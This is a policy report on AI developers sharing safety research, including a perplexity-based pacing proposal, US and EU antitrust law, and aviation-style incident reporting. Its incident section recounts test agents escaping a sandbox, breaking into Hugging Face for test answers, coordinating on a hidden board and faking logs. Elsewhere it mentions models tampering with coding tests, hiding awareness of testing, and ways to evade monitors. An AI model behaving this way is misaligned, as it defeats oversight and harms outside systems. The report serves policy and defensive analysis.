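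Developers have a common interest in preventing a catastrophe, but a smaller accident may hurt only the company that has it and can give its rivals time to get ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's leaders said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued for shared rules so that cautious companies would not be left behind.

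### Where safety and capability overlap

Reliability also makes AI products easier to sell. A business that lets an AI agent edit its software wants one that follows instructions and admits its mistakes. A method for training such an agent makes the model safer and the product better, so a developer that has one has a commercial reason not to share it.

The overlap is greatest in training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then reward it for doing tasks well (reinforcement learning). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this second stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless.

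If a model has learned to pass coding tests by tampering with them, fixing the tests makes it more honest and also a better programmer, because it now earns rewards only for code that works. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic has thousands of these training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic could warn its rivals about a type of fault without giving up much, but sharing the corrected environments would also give them valuable training material.

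Even test results can reveal how a company built its models. In November 2026, OpenAI published scores showing how well its models predicted text after pretraining, as part of a safety proposal. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the scores as confirmation that pretraining was still producing gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, inferred that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from later training, and that pretraining had begun to improve again with GPT-5.3. Both conclusions would help a rival decide how to use its computing power.

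### What each kind of work gives away

Sharing safety work can help a rival catch up or help an attacker. The table gives a rough judgement of each risk.

| Kind of work | Help to a rival | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Little from the design, more from detailed scores | Potentially a lot from the questions and answers |
| Security threats | Little | A lot, until developers fix the weakness |
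| Measurements of misbehaviour | Clues about training | Some |
| Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings | Some | Little, unless the tool guards a live product |
| Training methods | A lot | Usually little |
| Work on unreleased models | A lot | A lot, if access leaks |

Developers already share the designs of tests for dangerous capabilities. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success between the two groups shows how much the model helps. Publishing this design barely helps an attacker, but the test material can be more dangerous. For that reason, the Forum-funded prompts on bacterial weapons were still under review at the end of 2025. Developers could exchange such prompts in private, since each needs something similar.

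Information about security threats is the easiest for rivals to share. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google warned one another about customers who were copying their models, a practice all three wanted to stop.

Developers have been more willing to publish measurements of misbehaviour than their commercial interests would suggest. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its model Claude, in tests and in the company's own use. One reason for such openness, given in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is the growing need for "legible public communication" about why Claude and other systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to hide forbidden actions.

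The update by Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, also shows how a rival can use such results. OpenAI had reported that people could learn less about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour from its written reasoning than they could with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey cites this unflattering result, along with similar evidence about Claude, to explain why his team is changing its priorities.

Companies guard information about training much more closely. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which probably included details of how it trains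 its models. Withholding this information serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but it also makes sense on safety grounds if faster rivals would be less careful. An outsider can't tell which motive mattered more.

Access to unreleased models is just as sensitive. The testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned in 2026 would have covered only models already on sale. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams'. Anthropic wants them to verify its safety practices and report incidents, because it thinks the public needs more information while the world considers slowing AI development. It is apparently willing to give independent evaluators access that it would not give a competitor.

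### Can a tool stay shared once it guards a product?

Interpretability has been one of the most open areas of safety research. Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked with academics and non-profit researchers to write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which lists what the field still has to solve. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model knew it was being tested had influenced his team's change of approach.

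Openness can also bring improvements back to the original developer. Anthropic published a technique called the J-lens for reading the concepts a model is using partway through its calculations. A post on the forum LessWrong then described a variant, the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, incorporated the R-lens improvement in a third version and released the code, the trained lenses and a demonstration. Chemical probes from the Structural Genomics Consortium spread similarly, and their users added to their value.

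A more recent tool shows where openness may have to stop. A language model represents its internal state as long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method in which one copy of the model learns to describe a list in words and another learns to rebuild the list from that description. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so a useful description must contain information about the model's state.

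Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the training code, and trained versions for popular open models, "to support further work". Releasing the version for Claude would be much riskier, because both halves of the tool begin as copies of the model they explain. Anyone who received them would get something close to Claude.

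Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although these tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. They are becoming more important because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. But an attacker who knows exactly what triggers a monitor can try to avoid setting it off. A good monitor is also commercially valuable, since a company can let its agents do more if it can catch their mistakes quickly.

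Rivals can still share the general method. They could publish code for training a monitor on an open model, along with figures on how often it misses bad behaviour, and keep the monitors for their own products private. SEMATECH's members similarly shared work on suppliers' machines but kept their manufacturing recipes to themselves. As Anthropic's team spends more time on problems specific to Claude, however, its findings may become less useful to anyone else.

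### The proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits on model development. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

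Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ.

With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a score that developers agreed not to go below. Pachocki expected important new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of roughly 2.

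In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from the published scores that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. A rival could see from these figures that OpenAI's pretraining was improving seven times as fast as before, but not how OpenAI had done it.

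On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the broader case in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits rise as safety methods improved and require developers to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that their statement doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty for breaking the rules.

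Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, although he objected to relying on perplexity. Anthropic had matched its rival's disclosure in only 12 days, and outsiders, including Mowshowitz, had publicly urged it to. Neither company had to reveal its methods, which probably made the exchange much easier.

Kaplan's main objection was that perplexity measures only pretraining. According to 凤凰网科技, he gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 but a lower index score (137 versus 149). A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable model, before o3.

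Outsiders can't easily check these index scores. Anthropic adapted a public index from the research group Epoch AI, but its version relies mostly on internal tests and isn't directly comparable with the public one, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact scores. Pachocki himself listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties with his proposal.

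Kaplan also warned that companies could make their scores look worse without weakening their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some of the actual tokens. An auditor would notice this trick but might have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Finally, Kaplan worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims.

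Comparing companies creates another problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 120 for each. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 0.8. The second looks much better only because its tokens are shorter. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were not hard.

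The choice of test text is a bigger obstacle. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because OpenAI measured its models on its own software code and Anthropic used different data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a common test. The third party would have to keep the text secret so that nobody trained on it, and developers would have to let it test versions of their models they don't normally sell, taken straight after pretraining.

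Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it was lifted or broken. They think even a flawed limit would gain time and could be improved, provided a third party enforced it.

Kaplan suggested also tracking models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers than perplexity is. But Anthropic prevented METR from publishing most of its best evidence on the last of these. Anthropic has published some of its own figures on this speedup, so it may accept a common summary number, but it seems unlikely to let rivals inspect the underlying evidence.

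### Matching the method to the work

Test designs and interpretability code for open models are suited to open release because they help safety researchers outside the companies, who may improve them. Felstead also suggests that developers build models together for safety testing. They could deliberately train a model to misbehave, never sell it, and compare how well their tools detect the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already tested their tool on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents using the tool did better than those without it, and could find the problem even without seeing the model's training data. This would make such tools useful to auditors, because developers are especially reluctant to hand over training data.

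Developers need a closed exchange to share dangerous test questions and newly discovered ways around safeguards. The Forum already provides one for some of this material. Its members could also jointly analyse their private records of attempted misuse and of their agents' mistakes. These records may contain customers' secrets, so members could use federated learning, as the drug companies in MELLODDY did, to train a shared detector without showing one another the records.

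A shared detector would probably work better on written records than on models' internal activity, because text means much the same at any company, while two models may represent the same idea with quite different numbers. An attacker who learned to fool the detector could also try the same trick on every company that used it, so developers would be wise to keep running their own detectors alongside it.

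A trusted third party is the most realistic choice for handling unreleased models and evidence about training. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk at Anthropic, even though it had to withhold much of the evidence. An organisation with similar access to several developers could run a common test and warn them if they all had the same fault. It would be much less useful for spreading a better training method, because rivals would need the details it had promised to protect. A developer that wanted others to train safer models would have to publish its method and accept that some rivals might also use it to build better products.

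## Does competition law allow joint AI safety research?

American antitrust law allows rivals to do most kinds of safety research together, but it would probably stop them from agreeing to hold back their products. The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". If rivals agree to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, courts will usually treat the agreement as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend it by explaining why they made it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm.

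The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce competition law. Customers and competitors can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins normally receives three times the loss. A company on good terms with the federal government could therefore still be sued.

### What Congress changed in 1984

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 to reduce the legal risk of joint research. It extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that write technical standards in 2004. A court can still find a joint project illegal, because the Act gives no immunity from antitrust law, although people often describe it as an exemption.

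The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* requires courts to judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason. It also limits the damages a registered venture can owe. If customers prove that an unregistered venture cost them $100 million, its members may owe $300 million. Members of a registered venture would owe $100 million plus interest and the customers' legal costs. Members who win can recover their own legal costs only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, baseless or in bad faith. According to the Justice Department, qualifying ventures get the rule of reason automatically, and only the limit on damages depends on registration.

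To register, a group must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, naming its members and describing the nature and aims of the work. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and must show it to the members first. The limit on damages applies from the day of publication, or after 30 days if the agencies miss the deadline. The agencies keep the rest of the filing confidential. The group must notify them again within 90 days whenever its membership changes. Registration is not official approval, and members can't cite the agencies' handling of the filing in court as a sign that the project is lawful.

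The Act does not protect members who:

- exchange information about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require;
- restrict how a member markets or provides its own products, or what it produces outside the venture;
- divide a market between them;
- stop one another from doing other research, unless this is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of confidential information.

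These activities aren't always illegal, but ordinary antitrust law applies to them, including triple damages. Felstead also notes that the Act guarantees the rule of reason only to someone "making or performing a contract", so developers who swap results informally may not qualify.

The Act was partly meant to reassure businesses. In 1993 Congress observed that firms might have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle to useful cooperation. The legal change was modest, but Gordon Moore recalled that chipmakers had been afraid to compare notes, which suggests that the reassurance had some value.

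### From a shared laboratory to a shared delay

The legal risk for AI developers depends mainly on how far an agreement limits what each of them can sell. Agreeing to delay a product's release is riskier than setting up a joint laboratory, because the delay stops customers from buying the product, while the laboratory creates knowledge and leaves its members free to compete.

Funding a joint laboratory is the legally safest of the four activities considered here. The Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the analysis of research information, so a laboratory that built models designed to misbehave and tested ways to detect the misbehavior would probably qualify. The developers would sign a contract, register it and keep their sales plans out of the discussions. They would run into legal trouble if they also agreed to stop their own research on the subject, or to wait for one another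 before using the results.

In the late 1960s, the Justice Department alleged that American carmakers had used a cooperative programme on pollution controls to delay the technology the programme was meant to develop. No court found that they had, but joint research can create this danger. If every company waits for the joint project, none has to worry that a rival will solve the problem first.

Exchanging test results is a little riskier. The Act covers the exchange of research information, and a score on a biological weapons test contains no information about prices. But rivals may be able to infer from an unreleased model's results what it can do and roughly when it will go on sale. Felstead warns that sharing release dates or pricing plans could help companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Developers could reduce this risk by exchanging results only after release, or by having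 a third party report only whether a model passed.

A minimum safety standard raises harder questions because it can affect which products reach the market. Since 2004 the Act has protected standards organisations that are open, balance different interests, offer due process and appeals, and work by consensus. But it explicitly excludes their participants, so a developer whose employee helped to write a standard could still face triple damages. The Act would therefore protect the Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic better than it would protect the three companies, and it might not protect the Authority at all if they controlled it.

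The content of the standard matters too. A shared method for measuring whether a model deceives its users leaves each company free to decide what to do about the result. If the companies also promise not to sell a model that scores badly, they have agreed to limit the products they offer, and the Act's protection for research ventures no longer applies. A standard could also be too expensive for all but the largest developers to meet.

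An agreement to delay or limit a model carries the most risk under competition law, because it looks like a restriction of output. The common limits on model development that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would raise this problem if developers adopted them by agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe a scheme in which a dangerous test result at one developer would lead the others to pause similar work, and Felstead assesses four versions of it.

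| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because the developers have not agreed to anything |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable, since a court might condemn it per se |
| Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause when any developer's model fails | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still restricts another's output |
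| A law requires the pause | None from complying with it |

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that developers will stick to a pause only if they make firm commitments, check on one another and penalise anyone who cheats. But these measures would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a good enough defence. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". On this view, courts should count benefits to competition, such as better or cheaper products, but not wider benefits to society. This is no obstacle to joint research, which can easily lead to better products,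 but it is a serious one to a pause in AI development, whose supporters believe that competition itself has become dangerous.

Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the product. But the engineers could have made a similar argument about people who drive over badly built bridges, so a cautious lawyer would not rely on it.

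### The subscribers' lawsuit

Customers have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

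The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Their case depends on showing that the executives made an agreement. Publicly supporting the same idea is fairly weak evidence of one, and the suit may fail unless the plaintiffs find more. But the companies will have to pay for a defense even if they win, and the plaintiffs didn't need a federal official's approval to sue. The suit concerns an alleged slowdown, not joint research, so it doesn't show that a shared laboratory would be risky.

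### Is antitrust law a real obstacle?

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that most safety cooperation is probably lawful. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks courts would be unlikely to object to developers testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or building models together for safety tests. He worries more that uncertainty about the law could deter companies from lawful projects, because even a successful defence would cost them money and damage their reputations.

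There is some evidence that legal uncertainty discourages cooperation on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked the government to explain which kinds of safety coordination were allowed. Felstead also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to released models because they feared regulators. That is possible, but protecting trade secrets would have been reason enough. The two companies still ran those tests, and the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange warnings, so legal uncertainty has not prevented cooperation altogether.

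The companies don't agree about how much protection they need. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The Justice Department will already review a proposed project and state whether it intends to sue, but Felstead reported in November 2025 that no frontier developer had requested a review. Developers may have feared an ambiguous answer. Still, a company that blames antitrust law for not sharing research should at least be able to show that it has tried to register a venture or asked for a review.

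Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He believed that such regulations would protect established companies from new rivals (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking personally, but he leads one of the two agencies whose approval the companies would most want. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

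Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, is sceptical for a related reason. She called big technology companies' attempts to regulate themselves "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Opposition to an exemption therefore comes from both parties.

These objections are persuasive against a broad exemption for slowing development. The largest developers would decide when progress was too fast and would have an obvious interest in setting rules that suited their own models. The objections are much weaker against joint research, particularly if its results are public, because a new company could then download a good test for dangerous capabilities instead of developing its own.

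### Proposals for legal relief

Some of Felstead's proposals would require legislation from Congress. One would amend the 1984 Act to cover agreed pauses if they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and follow a transparent process that others can review. Another would copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which, unlike the 1984 Act, exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. Some AI safety research might already qualify for this exemption, but Felstead would prefer Congress to make this explicit.

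By May 2025, the Law Reform Institute had drafted a bill called the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. It would protect the exchange of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" if the purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. This seems sensible for research, because companies could share warnings without fearing damages, and the government could step in if they abused the protection. But "assistance" is vague, and companies might claim that it covered an agreement to delay a product. Congress would need to rule that out if it wanted to protect only research and warnings.

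The agencies could also act without Congress. Felstead suggests new guidelines with a safe harbour, which would describe safety work that the agencies would not normally challenge. Alternatively, developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a particular project. The department can reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Even a favourable letter would not prevent the department from suing later, and neither letters nor guidelines would bind states or private plaintiffs.

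A favourable letter combined with registration would probably give developers enough protection for joint research. The letter would make a federal case unlikely, and registration would limit the cost of a private one. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

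A law requiring a pause would be much safer for companies than permission to agree on one, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. It would also let elected officials set the conditions. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation. Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, under which the president can arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and give the companies a defence against antitrust claims. Using the act this way would also depend on Trump.

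### The American position in late 2026

For more than two decades, companies could consult guidelines on cooperation between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects the agencies would presume lawful. One covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Two AI developers working together might have met the research condition, but a body that included every leading developer would not have.

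The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, saying that the document relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect changes in the law. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. Under his leadership, the FTC later acknowledged that it had "left the industry without guidance in this important area". The agencies opened a public inquiry on 23 February 2026 and accepted comments until 24 April, according to the law firm Cadwalader (2026). Several respondents wanted protection for AI safety cooperation.

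In early July the agencies were still working on new guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November the Chamber published its antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI companies coordinating a slowdown. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One pointed to "a long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

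The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for a broad exemption from competition law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration's term means building defences against competitors. But Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official has also said enforcers need to hear more about possible safety projects before deciding whether they are a problem. Developers with a specific research project in mind could take that as an invitation to present it.

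### Research agreements in the European Union

Frontier developers sell their models in Europe too, so American permission would not be enough. The European Union has a block exemption for research agreements, a regulation that makes a category of agreements lawful if they meet its conditions. According to the regulation, which Felstead quotes, joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Consumers can then expect new or better products, or lower prices.

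This gives more protection than the American Act, because an agreement that meets the conditions is exempt from the ban on anticompetitive agreements. But the exemption generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, which could exclude a group of the largest AI developers. Such a group could still argue that its project was lawful, but it would have to rely on the facts of the project instead of the exemption.

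A joint laboratory could probably make that case, since each developer knows about different models and different failures. An agreement to slow down would not fit the regulation's reasoning well, because its immediate effect would be to delay new products. The EU's antitrust chief would probably be hard to persuade, since, according to Law360's headline, she thinks competition between AI companies reduces risk.

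## Could AI developers share incident data as airlines do?

AI developers could copy much of aviation's reporting system, but no regulator can yet offer them the leniency that persuades pilots and airlines to use it. In the October 2025 article *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins proposed an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. AI companies, regulators and academics would pool data and look for dangers before they caused serious harm. Every AI product would have a button for reporting a false or unsafe answer to both the company and the new body.

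Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, points out that airlines decided early not to compete on safety. AI developers have made no such decision, and some sell their products partly on safety. A button would also miss failures inside a developer's own laboratory, where some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, wants to keep three activities separate. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of warnings and lessons. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means stopping the damage and recovering from it, which falls mainly to the company concerned.

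The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It says companies will tell each other less if warning a rival can trigger a legal duty to report. That is probably true, but voluntary sharing would also let the Forum's members decide how much outsiders learn about their near misses.

### What SAFE would collect

The most detailed plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which covers security incidents involving AI agents. The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 120 member organisations include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, drafted the plan. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the draft for comment on 4 August 2026. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's reporting system for pilots as an example to learn from.

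Members would have to report any AI system that entered someone else's computers without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it lacked authority. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), they would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as the agent's instructions, actions and credentials. A company would have to report an incident even if its agent had mistaken a real environment for a simulation.

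The draft sets these deadlines, as reported by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data the incident may have exposed |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, if security, legal and investigative limits allow |
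| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. No single company would control its findings, and government agencies could take part only as observers. SAFE promises confidentiality and a focus on learning instead of blame, but gives members no legal protection.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported himself to NASA after straying into the edge of controlled airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of his instructions. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he explains that he trusted NASA because it is a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest. SAFE has no equivalent, and he thinks it is essential. He also thinks SAFE should publish its lessons by default, and that the company whose system failed should not decide alone whether publication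 is safe. These are good suggestions, since an exchange run by its participants may be slow to publish lessons that embarrass them.

SAFE was still a draft open for comment in early September, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members when the alliance launched in July. OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined in August. Their absence is a serious weakness, but SAFE could still be useful without them because it would also take reports from cloud providers, researchers and businesses that use AI, who could describe failures of a non-member's model.

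### The Hugging Face break-in, step by step

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. They found an unknown flaw in that service and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

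An aviation-style process starts when somebody reports a problem, preferably before it causes harm. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, but AI had no counterpart to NASA's system. With one, an employee could have described the activity in confidence to a neutral body, which could have asked other developers whether they had seen anything similar. In July Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

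The process would have stopped again at the state government. California officials said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, and the state's law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The public learned what had happened because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also notified European Union authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI.

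Next, investigators would reconstruct the event. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that an agent's harness, the software through which it acts, could serve as its flight recorder. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to its records. Around 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, and 700 of them had joined the attack. But the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so an AI flight recorder would have to store its data where agents could not change it.

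OpenAI restricted the investigators to 18 days of activity, starting in late June. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Aviation investigators have much more freedom, and after the 2025 collision near Washington they blamed the FAA itself.

The disclosure did help spread the warning. Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes within days, which suggests that one developer's report can lead others to disclose their own problems. But the final step, checking that companies have fixed the fault, would have depended on OpenAI. FAA inspectors can watch an airline more closely if it ignores a known risk, but the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law that would give an agency the same role.

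### How good is the comparison?

Developers don't yet agree on what they should report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition covers events that caused harm and near misses that could have. SAFE's categories are narrower but easier to apply, since a company can usually establish whether its agent entered someone else's system. The problem seems solvable, but the FAA's lack of a standard definition for a close encounter between aircraft shows that leaving a term undefined can do a lot of damage.

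AI systems are also harder to compare than aircraft. Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, whereas each frontier developer trains its own models and soon replaces them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) considers aviation an imperfect model because AI changes so quickly and people disagree more about what to measure. Even so, AI models from at least three developers gained unauthorised access to outside systems in 2026. Lessons about containing and monitoring agents would probably transfer between developers better than lessons about one model's behaviour.

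AI developers would probably have plenty of near misses to share. Uber uses a system that monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. If an agent tried to cross a forbidden boundary in one session out of 100,000, Uber alone would have about two attempts a day. The difficulty is noticing them and deciding which ones matter. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says near misses would be SAFE's most valuable material, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to get past a boundary.

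Sharing AI incident data could help hostile users, a problem that aviation mostly avoids. A full record of how an agent escaped could help someone make another agent do the same, whereas a report about false terrain warnings doesn't help anyone crash an aircraft. Software companies usually deal with this by fixing a flaw before they publish it. That would have worked for the faulty service in OpenAI's sandbox. It works less well for a model's behaviour because, as Krell points out, there is often no patch to issue. In such cases, SAFE could publish tests and detection rules and keep the full record private.

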